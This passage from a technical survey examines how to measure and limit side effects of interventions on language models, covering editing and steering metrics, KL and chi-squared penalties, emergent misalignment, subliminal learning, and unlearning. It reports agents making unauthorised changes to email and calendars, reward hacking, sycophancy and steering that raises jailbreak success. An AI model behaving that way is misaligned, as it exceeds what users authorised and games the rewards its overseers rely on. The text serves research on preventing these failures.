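The most direct test of side effects compares an agent's changes with those the user authorised, without using a distance measure. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, it listed the authorised changes and counted any others as collateral damage, apart from routine bookkeeping. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

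Much of the damage came from ambiguous requests. A user might ask a model to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two, and the model was supposed to ask which one. The models made a change without asking in 38.8% of these cases. On the unambiguous tasks, only 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change.

The email example also shows why the researchers used a list. Forwarding one email is as irreversible as forwarding the other, so a measure of reversibility would give both the same score, although the user wanted only one sent. A list of authorised changes can distinguish the two, but someone has to write one for every task, and general measures of impact were meant to avoid that work.

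## When changing the measure changes the intervention

Researchers who steer activations disagree about which matrix should define the size of a step, and their choices lead to different steps. But *LEACE* proves that for linear erasure, every such matrix gives the same minimal intervention. These results are compatible because the choice of measure matters when several interventions achieve the goal and different ones are smallest under different measures.

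### Changing one vector

The steering formula and the two-weight example both minimise dᵀMd subject to q·d = r. As before, the solution for an invertible M is d = r M⁻¹q / (qᵀM⁻¹q). To check that this is the minimum, we can write any other change that meets the goal as d + e. Both changes have the same dot product with q, so q·e = 0. Replacing d with d + e in dᵀMd gives dᵀMd + 2dᵀMe + eᵀMe. The middle term is zero because Md is a multiple of q and q·e = 0, so the new value is larger by eᵀMe.

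The solution points along M⁻¹q, so two measures give the same change only if their versions of M⁻¹q are parallel.

Wang and colleagues, who developed FishBack, work out how much the wrong matrix costs. If M gives the true cost and an engineer uses N instead, the resulting change costs more than the best one by a factor of

```
(qᵀN⁻¹M N⁻¹q)(qᵀM⁻¹q) / (qᵀN⁻¹q)²
```

In the two-weight example, q = (1, 1), M = diag(1, 9) and N is the identity. The factor is 10 × (10/9) / 4, or about 2.78. If q were (1, 0), the factor would be 1, and the choice between the two matrices would make no difference.

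When N is the identity, a standard inequality limits the factor to (κ + 1)²/4κ, where κ is M's largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. For κ = 9 the limit is 2.78, so the example is the worst case. In real models the limit is very loose. The median κ in GPT-2 Small was between 49 and 95 million, depending on the layer, which puts the limit above 12 million, yet the Euclidean version of FishBack typically caused only 1.3 times as much off-target divergence there. The experiments did not take the exact minimal step, which may explain part of the gap. The direction of q also matters, because a better matrix gives no gain when q lies along one of M's eigenvectors. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, the way q spread across the eigenvectors predicted the gain fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.62, but at the early layers it had almost no predictive value.

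### Changing a linear map

Model editing changes a matrix instead of a vector. Let D be the change, let the columns of K be the inputs to edit, and let R hold the required changes in their outputs. The problem is

```
minimise tr(G D A Dᵀ), subject to: D K = R
```

If A is the second-moment matrix of typical inputs x, the cost is the average of (Dx)ᵀG(Dx). A therefore records which inputs matter, and G records which outputs matter. Kwon and colleagues prove that the following change is optimal:

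```
D = R (KᵀA⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀA⁻¹
```

G does not appear in it. The proof follows the one for vectors. Any other change that meets the goal is D + E, where EK = 0. The cross term in its cost is 2 tr(G D A Eᵀ), and DA equals R(KᵀA⁻¹K)⁻¹Kᵀ. The cross term therefore contains KᵀEᵀ, which is the transpose of EK and so equals zero. What remains is the cost of D plus tr(G E A Eᵀ), which is never negative. (If G gives some output direction no weight at all, other changes can tie with D, but none can beat it.)

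G could change the answer only by trading a smaller change in one output for a larger change in another. The goal rules this out because it fixes every output on the edited inputs. In the example with two outputs, the first had to rise by 1 and the second to fall by 2, and the best rows were (0.9, 0.1) and (−1.8, −0.2). Weighting the second output a hundred times as heavily raises the measured size of the change from 4.5 to 360.9, but the best rows stay the same.

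With a single key, this solution is the ROME update. MEMIT's update approaches it as λ shrinks to zero, provided there are no earlier edits to protect. Developers using these editors can therefore ignore G and concentrate on the text used to estimate A. Kwon and colleagues used OLMo-2, whose training data is public, to test how much that text matters. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, the model scored 35% on school mathematics when A was estimated from Wikipedia and 49% when it was estimated from the real training mixture. The corresponding scores on a programming test were 14% and 24%. The edits themselves worked slightly less well with the training mixture.

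### Erasure is the same problem

LEACE turns out to be an edit of this kind. Suppose erasure changes each centred representation from x to x + Dx. The concept's covariance with the representation, Σ_XZ, then becomes Σ_XZ + DΣ_XZ. Erasing the concept means setting this to zero, so the constraint is

```
D Σ_XZ = −Σ_XZ
```

This is DK = R with K = Σ_XZ, R = −Σ_XZ, and A equal to the covariance matrix of the representations. In the earlier erasure example, Σ_XZ was (0.6, 0), and the two features had variance 1 and covariance 0.8. The formula gives a matrix D with rows (−1, 0.8) and (0, 0). Adding Dx to x replaces x₁ with 0.8x₂ and leaves x₂ unchanged, as LEACE does.

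LEACE is therefore optimal under every fixed weighting for the same reason that ROME is. The weighting applies to the map's output, and the constraint does not allow trading one output against another.

The *LEACE* paper suggests treating the weighting as a local approximation to any divergence, such as KL. But the theorem requires the same weighting for every representation, and the weighting that approximates KL generally differs from one representation to another.

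### Where the cancellation fails

G can matter again when the constraint is soft. If the error on the new facts and the disturbance weight the outputs the same way, as they do in MEMIT, the weights still cancel. If only the disturbance has weights, each output effectively has its own λ. In the two-output example, suppose λ = 0.1 and disturbance to the second output is weighted ten times as heavily. The first output then changes by 0.92 instead of the requested 1, and the second by −1.05 instead of −2.

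A goal that specifies only the model's answer also leaves a choice, because many changes in a layer's output can produce the same answer. Suppose the answer depends on the sum of two outputs, and the sum has to rise by 1. The smallest edit that changes the outputs by a vector v has squared size vᵀGv / (kᵀA⁻¹k), so the engineer has to choose the v that minimises vᵀGv, which is the one-vector problem again. With equal weights, v is (0.5, 0.5), and with G = diag(1, 9), it is (0.9, 0.1). ROME makes this choice in its first stage, when it searches for v_new.

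The choice of measure also affects how an edit is divided among layers. *CurvDelta* (2026) bounds the harm to preserved behaviour by half the sum of κ_l‖ΔW_l‖² over the edited layers, where κ_l measures how sensitive that behaviour is to changes in layer l. If two layers can contribute equally well to an edit but one is nine times as sensitive, minimizing this bound puts 90% of the change in the less sensitive layer, while minimizing Euclidean distance divides the change equally.

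*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) presents an editor for these conditions. It trains the model on the new answers but restricts the changes to directions that barely affect the model's predictions on sample text. To find these directions, it approximates the effect on predictions using two matrices per layer, like A and G, which score input and output directions. It allows a change if the product of the two scores is low. For example, a change along an input direction that scores 9 is acceptable if the affected output direction scores 0.01. AlphaEdit would freeze that input direction regardless of the output direction's score.

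Their most controlled test used an image classifier small enough for exact calculations. They trained it on handwritten digits, then on clothing, and varied how many directions each measure left free. Measures that included the outputs gave a good balance between learning the new task and keeping the old one, but a measure based only on inputs did worse. They then made 3,000 factual edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adam-NSCL is the closest comparison in the table, because it also restricts ordinary training but uses only input statistics.

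| Method | Costs used | Edits correct, with question-answering context | Edits correct, without it | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 2.1% | 2.9% | 73.5% |
| Adam-NSCL | Inputs | 16.6% | 1.9% | 39.5% |
| AlphaEdit | Inputs | 70.1% | 48.1% | 45.5% |
| CrispEdit | Inputs and outputs | 80.5% | 57.4% | 76.0% |

This supports including the outputs when the goal is an answer, though other differences between the methods may also contribute. But on another dataset, AlphaEdit got 73.9% of edits right without the context, compared with 28.4% for CrispEdit. CrispEdit's approximation also treats layers as independent, so it misses cases where changes in two layers amplify each other.

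The cancellation also fails when the weighting varies with the input. A small change to a model's scores has a larger effect on KL when the model is uncertain than when it is confident. For a yes-or-no answer, changing the log-odds by a small amount c produces a KL of about ½p(1 − p)c², where p is the current probability of "yes". The weight ½p(1 − p) is 0.125 at p = 0.5 but only 0.005 at p = 0.01.

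Suppose the two-weight model's output is now the log-odds of "yes", and the goal is again to raise that output on (1, 1) by 1. The model currently assigns "yes" a probability of 50% on the input (1, 3) and 1% on (1, −3). With equal weights on these two inputs, the best edit is (0.9, 0.1), as before. With the KL weights, it is about (1.40, −0.40).

| Edit | "Yes" on (1, 3), originally 50% | "Yes" on (1, −3), originally 1% | Average KL(old ‖ new) | Average KL(new ‖ old) |
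|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 77% | 1.8% | 0.086 | 0.077 |
| (1.40, −0.40) | 55% | 12% | 0.048 | 0.098 |

Because there is only one output here, the edit would be the same under any fixed G. The second edit limits the change to the uncertain answer but makes the unlikely one twelve times as probable. Forward KL is lower for the second edit, while reverse KL is lower for the first.

### Small changes in probability

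The two directions of KL disagree here because the changes are large. For small changes they agree, and so do most other f-divergences. An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities:

```
D_f(new ‖ old) = Σ old(y) · f(new(y)/old(y))
```

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. As *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) sets out, f(t) = t log t gives KL(new ‖ old), and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives chi-squared, which is the sum of (new − old)²/old.

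Let u(y) be the proportional change in an output's probability, so that new = old × (1 + u). If every u is small and f is smooth, f(1 + u) is about f′(1)u + ½f″(1)u². The average of u under the old distribution is zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. That leaves

```
D_f(new ‖ old) ≈ ½ f″(1) · chi-squared(new ‖ old)
```

For small changes, all smooth f-divergences with f″(1) > 0 are therefore the same measure up to a constant factor. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) notes that they are also symmetric at this scale. If the probability of "yes" moves from 50% to 51%, KL is 0.0002 in both directions and chi-squared is 0.0004. Rényi divergences behave the same way under regularity conditions given in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026).

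Total variation is an exception because the function f that defines it, ½|t − 1|, has a corner at t = 1. Raising a probability from 50% to 51% or from 10% to 11% gives a total variation of 0.01 in both cases, but chi-squared is nearly three times as large in the second.

Because of this agreement, when a method takes many small steps and measures each one from the current model, the lowest-divergence direction for each step is practically the same under every smooth f-divergence. The choice of divergence therefore hardly affects the path, however far the steps go in total. It matters only if the method also measures the distance from the original model.

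### A rare output

In these approximations, a change is "small" if it is small relative to the original probability. A rise of one percentage point is small for an answer that the model gives half the time, but large for one it almost never gives. In *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, Zhang (2025) therefore assumes that every probability is positive when using these approximations, and lets the constants depend on the smallest probability.

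Suppose one intervention raises the probability of a harmful output from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100, and another raises the probability of a harmless answer from 50% to 57%. In both cases, the probabilities of all other outputs stay in the same proportion to one another.

| Measure | Harmful output, 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 | Harmless answer, 50% to 57% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.070 |
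| KL(old ‖ new) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KL(new ‖ old) | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Chi-squared(new ‖ old) | 100 | 0.020 |

An engineer who picks the intervention with the smaller distance would choose the first under total variation and the second under reverse KL or chi-squared. Their distances are nearly equal under forward KL.

The differences come from the formulas. Total variation measures only how much probability moves, which is about 0.01. The old model almost never produced the harmful output, so nearly all of the forward KL comes from the slight fall in the probability of everything else. In reverse KL, the harmful output contributes 0.01 × log(10,000), or 0.092, and the other outputs subtract 0.010. Chi-squared divides the harmful output's squared change in probability, 0.0001, by its old probability, 0.000001.

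If the harmful output had started at 1 in a trillion, total variation and forward KL would still be about 0.010. Reverse KL would rise to 0.22 and chi-squared to 100 million. Chi-squared is therefore very sensitive to the old probability, which may be hard to estimate for an output that never appeared in testing.

Some relations between the measures hold for changes of any size. Zhang uses the standard bound that total variation squared is at most half the KL divergence. A forward KL of 0.01 therefore means that no output's probability has moved by more than about 7 percentage points, and the harmless answer comes close to that limit. Within this bound, a rare output can still become thousands of times as common.

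The quadratic approximation fails badly for the harmful output. Half of chi-squared is 50, thousands of times the true forward KL. The version based on log-odds gives a value that is far too low. The log-odds rise by c = 9.2, so ½p(1 − p)c² with p = 0.000001 is 0.00004, less than a two-hundredth of the true value. The approximation is accurate only for much smaller changes, such as a rise from 1 in a million to 1.1 in a million.

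### Checking whether the choice matters

A practitioner can usually find out whether the measure matters without deciding which one is right:

1. Check what the goal leaves free. If the intervention changes one linear map and the goal fixes all of its outputs on the edited inputs, skip any fixed output weighting and compare different samples of text for A.
2. If the goal leaves some freedom, take two plausible cost matrices and calculate the factor given earlier, using each in turn as the true cost. If both results are close to 1, either matrix will do. A factor of 2 or more is a reason to test both interventions.
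3. Compare the output probabilities before and after the intervention. If every ratio of new to old lies between about 0.9 and 1.1, the smooth f-divergences will agree closely, apart from their constants. If any ratio is far outside that range, score the candidate interventions with both directions of KL and with chi-squared, and see whether the ranking changes.

The third check needs outputs that ordinary sampling may miss. An output with a probability of 1 in 100 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 will almost certainly not appear. For a known harmful answer, it is better to directly calculate the probability that each model assigns to it.

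## Which measures register safety-relevant side effects

When two measures lead to different interventions, a developer has to choose between them. Experiments can help if they keep the training task fixed, vary the measure of closeness to the original model, and record how much harmful behaviour follows.

### Outputs or activations

Kaczér and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind, comparing the KL and activation penalties described earlier. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one of four areas: insecure code, or bad legal, medical or security advice. They then asked it open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, and another model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. They counted a coherent answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100.

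They also measured how often the model gave harmful answers in the area it was trained on. Those answers stand in for whatever narrow behaviour a customer wants to teach, so a good penalty should lower the general rate of harmful answers without changing the rate in the trained area.

| Training data | General misalignment: no penalty | Activation penalty | KL penalty | Misalignment in the trained area: no penalty | Activation penalty | KL penalty |
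|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 3.64% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 52.98% | 25.69% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 26.75% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 22.03% | 8.73% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 20.21% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 51.27% | 35.77% |
| Security | 26.25% | 24.42% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 17.70% | 6.57% |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by more than 90% on every dataset, while the activation penalty had almost no effect. The KL penalty also reduced what the model learned in the trained area by 31% to 62%. It had similar results on a 32-billion-parameter model. On the medical data, for example, general misalignment fell from 35.42% to 2.50%.

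The activation penalty was probably too weak to matter at any strength tested, so the paper's results don't establish that activation distance cannot register this side effect. On the medical data, the researchers varied the penalty's strength by a factor of 100. General misalignment stayed between 20.2% and 21.7%, and misalignment in the trained area between 51.3% and 53.3%. A penalty that held the activations in place should have made the training task harder to learn, but this one didn't.

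The strength of the KL penalty mattered a great deal:

| KL strength, medical data | General misalignment | Misalignment in the trained area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 0.79% |

At a strength of 0.03, the KL penalty halved general misalignment without weakening the narrow behaviour, so it can separate the two to some extent. Stronger penalties suppressed both. The best strength also depends on the data. A strength of 0.03 removed most of the general misalignment caused by insecure code, but only about a quarter of that caused by legal advice.

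Each of these figures comes from a single run. The paper reports the legal result for KL as 2.21% in one place and 2.96% in another, so differences of that size mean little, but the gap between 20% and 2% is too large to dismiss. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reproduced emergent misalignment but found the effect sensitive to superficial features of the training data. For instance, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones.

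### What KL costs on harmless tasks

The arithmetic task that the KL penalty interfered with redefines the usual symbols. In the simplest version, + and × trade places, so 4 + 2 is 8. After fine-tuning without a penalty, the model scored between 30% and 38% on the three versions with redefined symbols. With the KL penalty, it scored 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The activation penalty did not interfere with learning here, which is expected because it was too weak to have any effect.

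KL didn't lower the score on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, either. The model scored 0% before training, 41.60% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.55% with KL. The difference is probably due to how confident the original model was. It gives almost all its probability to "6" as the answer to 4 + 2, and KL heavily penalizes moving probability to an answer that the original nearly ruled out. If the model was only unsure about Faroese, KL would penalize learning the right answers much less.

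Kaczér and colleagues also trained a smaller model on school mathematics by reinforcement learning, with three runs per setting. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a KL penalty, and to 87.7% with a penalty strength of 0.1. With a strength of 1.0, accuracy was 61.3%, lower than before training. Whether a model can still learn a task well under a KL penalty therefore depends on how far the task requires it to move away from answers to which it originally gave high probability.

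### Where to measure closeness

Kaczér and colleagues measured KL on the fine-tuning examples themselves, which are the inputs on which the model is supposed to change. The two-weight model shows why this is a problem. Suppose its output on (1, 1) has to rise by 1, and the penalty measures only the change in that output. The weight changes (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and (7, −6) then all receive the same penalty, and the only way to lower it is to raise the output by less than 1.

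A language model is a less extreme case. At each position, training raises the probability of the one word that appears in the data, while KL also depends on the probabilities of all the other words. A KL penalty can therefore favour some ways of fitting the data over others, which may be why a weak penalty reduced general misalignment without reducing task performance.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues measured closeness to the original model on inputs outside the narrow training task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and penalised KL divergence from the original model on about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Of the seven methods they compared, the KL penalty and a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers gave the best trade-offs between learning the narrow behaviour and staying aligned elsewhere.

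Mixing the same 300 examples into the training data did not help, and slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight did help, but the model then learned less of the task. One reader of the post found the difference from the KL penalty surprising, because a KL penalty on answers that the original model wrote should act much like extra training on them. But if someone else wrote the answers, learning to reproduce them changes the model, while a KL penalty has no effect until the model starts to move away from its original predictions.

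This seems to conflict with Kaczér and colleagues' finding that mixing works well. When they added 5% general instruction data, about 270 randomly chosen examples, general misalignment on the medical dataset fell from 19.75% to 4.42%. When they instead chose examples that were much less probable under misaligned models, it fell to 1.48%. The kind of data probably explains much of the disagreement, since Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from mixing when they used more varied safety examples.

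Their second experiment involved sycophancy. They trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using examples in which, whenever the user proposed an answer, it was correct. The model became better at mathematics but more inclined to confirm users' mistakes, including those about medicine and capital cities. Their alignment data consisted of examples of an assistant correcting false claims about capitals.

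A KL penalty on these examples looked promising, as did a penalty on changes in activations at every hidden layer. The top-ranked method removed the component of each training step that lay along the gradient for the alignment data. The results varied a lot across six runs, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the activation result is another reason not to dismiss activation distance based on Kaczér and colleagues' experiment, which used different inputs, layers and models.

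The alignment data mostly protected behaviour that resembled it. Only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy about greatest common divisors. A toy experiment gave a similar result. Researchers taught a model a rule for assigning colours to words, then reversed the rule for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding five words from one other category to the training data generally restored accuracy on that category and improved it on some others. Accuracy recovered slowly on words for negative emotions, which were the closest in meaning to the reversed ones. This experiment mixed in data instead of using a penalty. A developer choosing where to measure closeness should therefore include inputs close to the task, where spillover is most likely, and inputs from any area where a failure would be serious.

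### Limiting one direction

A developer who knows which side effect to look for can measure only that one. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this for subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's data even though the data never mention it. They instructed a teacher to be malicious and had it write number sequences. They then removed the instruction and any recognisable cues, and fine-tuned a student on the numbers. The student's rate of malicious answers to unrelated questions rose from 0% to 29.55%.

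Their penalty uses a fixed set of questions with safe and malicious answers. Before training, they work out a vector w that separates the log-probabilities the model gives these answers under malicious instructions from those it gives under neutral ones. During training they track

```
drift = w · (log-probabilities now − log-probabilities before training)
```

The penalty is zero while the drift stays within a narrow band around zero, and outside the band it grows with the square of the excess. Suppose there is one malicious answer and one safe one, and w = (1, −1). Raising both log-probabilities by 1 gives a drift of 0, while raising the malicious answer's by 1 and lowering the safe answer's by 1 gives a drift of 2. Apart from the band, this is a weighted norm with M = wwᵀ, so movement at right angles to w is not penalized.

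| Penalty | Malicious answers | Accuracy on the number task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.55% | 99.87% |
| Trait direction | 6.45% | 99.88% |
| KL, strength 1 | 20.06% | 96.36% |
| KL, strength 2 | 9.87% | 91.11% |
| KL, strength 5 | 3.57% | 87.55% |

KL was eventually safer than the trait penalty, but it lost about 12 points of accuracy. Because the study varied the strength of KL, this comparison is fairer than one between two arbitrary settings. However, each average comes from three runs, and the trait penalty's result varied between runs by nearly as much as its average.

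With the trait penalty, the measured drift ended at almost exactly zero, yet about 6% of the answers were still malicious, so one direction did not capture the whole trait. In a related experiment, the teacher had a preference for owls. Using a direction built from shuffled labels cut the student's preference for owls from 15.4% to 2.6%, nearly as low as the 2.0% reached with the correct direction. A random direction at right angles to the correct one cut it only to 13.0%. These results leave some doubt about how much of the benefit comes from finding the right direction.

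The approach works only for traits that someone has specified. Liu, Dong and colleagues limited two traits at once, owls and malice, with good results, but they list large or unknown sets of traits as an open problem. The penalty also reduced accuracy more on Llama-3.1-8B, by about 4 points in the animal experiments.

Kaczér and colleagues instead added a trait direction, an "evil" vector, to the activations during training, so that training would push the weights less in that direction. This reduced general misalignment on the medical data to 0.17%. But in reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy ended at 66% or 38%, depending on the vector's strength, compared with 90.7% without the vector.

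### Damage to refusals

An intervention can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering vectors meant for harmless purposes can raise the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The paper's explanation is that the first few words of an answer largely determine whether the model refuses, and steering can make a cooperative opening more likely and a refusal less likely.

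An average can easily hide a safety-relevant side effect. Suppose steering lowers the chance that a model refuses a harmful request from 99% to 50%, entirely through its effect on the first word. The forward KL at that word is 0.64. Averaged over a 500-word answer, it is about 0.0013 per word. If only one test prompt in a thousand is harmful, and nothing changes on the others, the overall average is about 0.0000013. A developer who separately measured the first few words of answers to harmful requests would see the full change.

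Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that changing a model's weights to remove its refusals in one area, such as cybersecurity, can cause misalignment in others. They removed the refusals on purpose, so this doesn't establish that an ordinary factual edit would weaken refusals, but it is a reason to test them both inside and outside the edited area.

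### Rare errors in a reward

KL penalties are most familiar from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train a language model to maximize the predicted rating minus a multiple of KL(new ‖ original). They include the penalty because the reward model makes mistakes and is more likely to be accurate on answers like those it learned from. Without the penalty, the language model may exploit those mistakes to get high scores, which is called reward hacking.

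Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence from the original model does not guarantee that a higher reward makes the model more useful. They write the predicted reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows, a model can reach any average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero and be no more useful than the original.

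Suppose the original model has a 1/t³ probability of giving an answer whose score is too high by t. If the new model gives that answer with probability 10/t, the average reward rises by about 10, whatever t is.

| Error in the score, t | Original probability | New probability | KL(new ‖ original) | Chi-squared(new ‖ original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
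| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10 million |

The larger the error, the less often the model has to exploit it, and the smaller the KL. This doesn't hold for light-tailed errors. If an error of 1,000 had an original probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the same gain in reward would need a KL of about 9.9. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty can make the true value arbitrarily high if the errors and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value is unbounded.

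*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that if the original model rarely hacks its reward and the KL is small, the new model will also rarely hack it. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover how bad the results of a hack are. In the table, the hack that occurs less often exploits the larger error.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the results are somewhat reassuring. One model's scores for a chat model's answers looked light-tailed, as did the other's scores for random text. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If a model used the best example they found 1% of the time, its KL would be more than 13, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The exploit in the theorem, by contrast, gains a large reward with a small KL. They caution that future rewards may have heavier tails, and that errors are probably not independent of true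 value. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Training may not find them, and a bounded reward rules them out.

### Chi-squared and visited states

In the table, chi-squared grows as KL shrinks. If the reward has a finite variance under the original model, its average cannot rise by more than its standard deviation times the square root of chi-squared, so a vanishing chi-squared rules out a large gain. (With infinite variance, this protection disappears.)

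Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a guarantee on a similar idea. They assume that the proxy reward used in training has a correlation r with the true reward in the situations the original policy encounters. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes in normal traffic. But when they trained simulated self-driving cars to maximise it, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps was stuck.

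Human drivers almost never do this, so a measure that charges heavily for unfamiliar situations should discourage it. The paper proves that

```
true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r
```

The true and proxy gains are in standard deviations under the original policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between how often the new and original policies visit each combination of state and action. If r = 0.8, χ² = 9 and the proxy gain is 2, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.8)/0.8 = 0.25. With a proxy gain of 1.5, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

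The usual penalty in RLHF compares the new policy's choices with the original's in each state, but small differences in choices can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward penalized spending on insulin. One policy gave slightly less insulin than the original at each step, so its choices looked similar, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on choices alone can guarantee a minimum gain in true reward.

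The penalties were tested in five environments. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
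| KL, choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

The choice of what to compare often mattered more than the choice of divergence. For glucose, comparing visited states and actions instead of choices improved the KL result by 24.5, and then replacing KL with chi-squared added only 1.3. The gridworld was an exception, where most of the improvement came from chi-squared. When the penalty compared only states, KL did slightly better than chi-squared on pandemic policy. Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a developer would not normally have.

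For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, comparing choices is the same as comparing visited states, so only the choice of divergence can matter. Chi-squared's lead in that setting was within the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between choices and visited states to become important for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. Comparing visited states is harder, because they had to train a separate network to estimate the divergence, whereas a developer can calculate a KL divergence between choices directly.

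### Objections to distance penalties

Later work questions how much any such penalty can achieve. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* observes that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not in what direction, and that it does not depend on which answers are correct. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that such penalties, including Laidlaw and colleagues' versions, need a fairly good original policy or proxy reward to get near-optimal results. If both are poor, a policy that stays close to the original keeps the original's faults, and one that moves away exploits the flaws in the proxy.

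*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a bad reward without fixing the reward itself. The paper notes that some recent large training runs for reasoning have dropped the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on steep gradients, on the grounds that reward models are more accurate where the reward is flat, and reports better results than KL in several experiments.

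*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far an answer's features, as the reward model represents them, lie from those typical of the model before reinforcement learning. It weights this distance by the inverse of the features' covariance, so a shift counts most in the directions where typical answers vary least. ROME and COAST do the opposite. If typical features have a covariance of diag(1, 9), a unit step along the second axis counts nine times as much as one along the first in ROME and COAST, but a ninth as much in this method. The weightings differ because ROME and COAST are meant to avoid disturbing what the model often uses, while this penalty is meant to keep the model away from answers that the reward model has rarely encountered.

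## Whether the smallest change is the safest

The penalties in the last section keep a model close to the original, which makes sense if the original behaves well. But when a developer wants to remove knowledge from a model, the original still has that knowledge. If the developer changes the model only slightly, modest further training may bring the knowledge back, which researchers call relearning.

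There is still a good case for small changes. Tests of the original model are better evidence about a model close to it than about a distant one. Large changes can destroy abilities, as happened when repeated edits made the weights grow. A small change is also easier to undo if it turns out to be a mistake, though anyone else who can train the model can undo it too.

### How further training undoes a change

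This can happen in a linear model with two weights that both start at 1. The developer wants to lower the output on the input to be forgotten, (1, 1), from 2 to 1, and would like the output on a retained input, (1, 0), to stay at 1. Someone later trains the model on the retained input alone until its output there is 1 again. This training can change only the first weight, because the retained input multiplies the second by zero.

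| Change to the weights | Length | Retained output | Forgotten output | Forgotten output after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Further training on the retained input undoes half the effect of the shortest change. The other two changes are the same length as each other, but this training completely reverses one and leaves the other intact. Only the reversed one altered the weight that the retained input uses, so repairing the retained output also restores the forgotten one. None of the three changes lasts if the model is trained on the forgotten input itself.

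### Distance as a predictor

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied relearning in image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a model can usually recognise a typical one without having trained on it.

The retrained model recognised about half of the forgotten pictures, and several unlearning methods lowered accuracy to a similar level. The researchers then trained the unlearned models further on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for several methods, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. Those models had therefore kept information that the first accuracy test did not detect.

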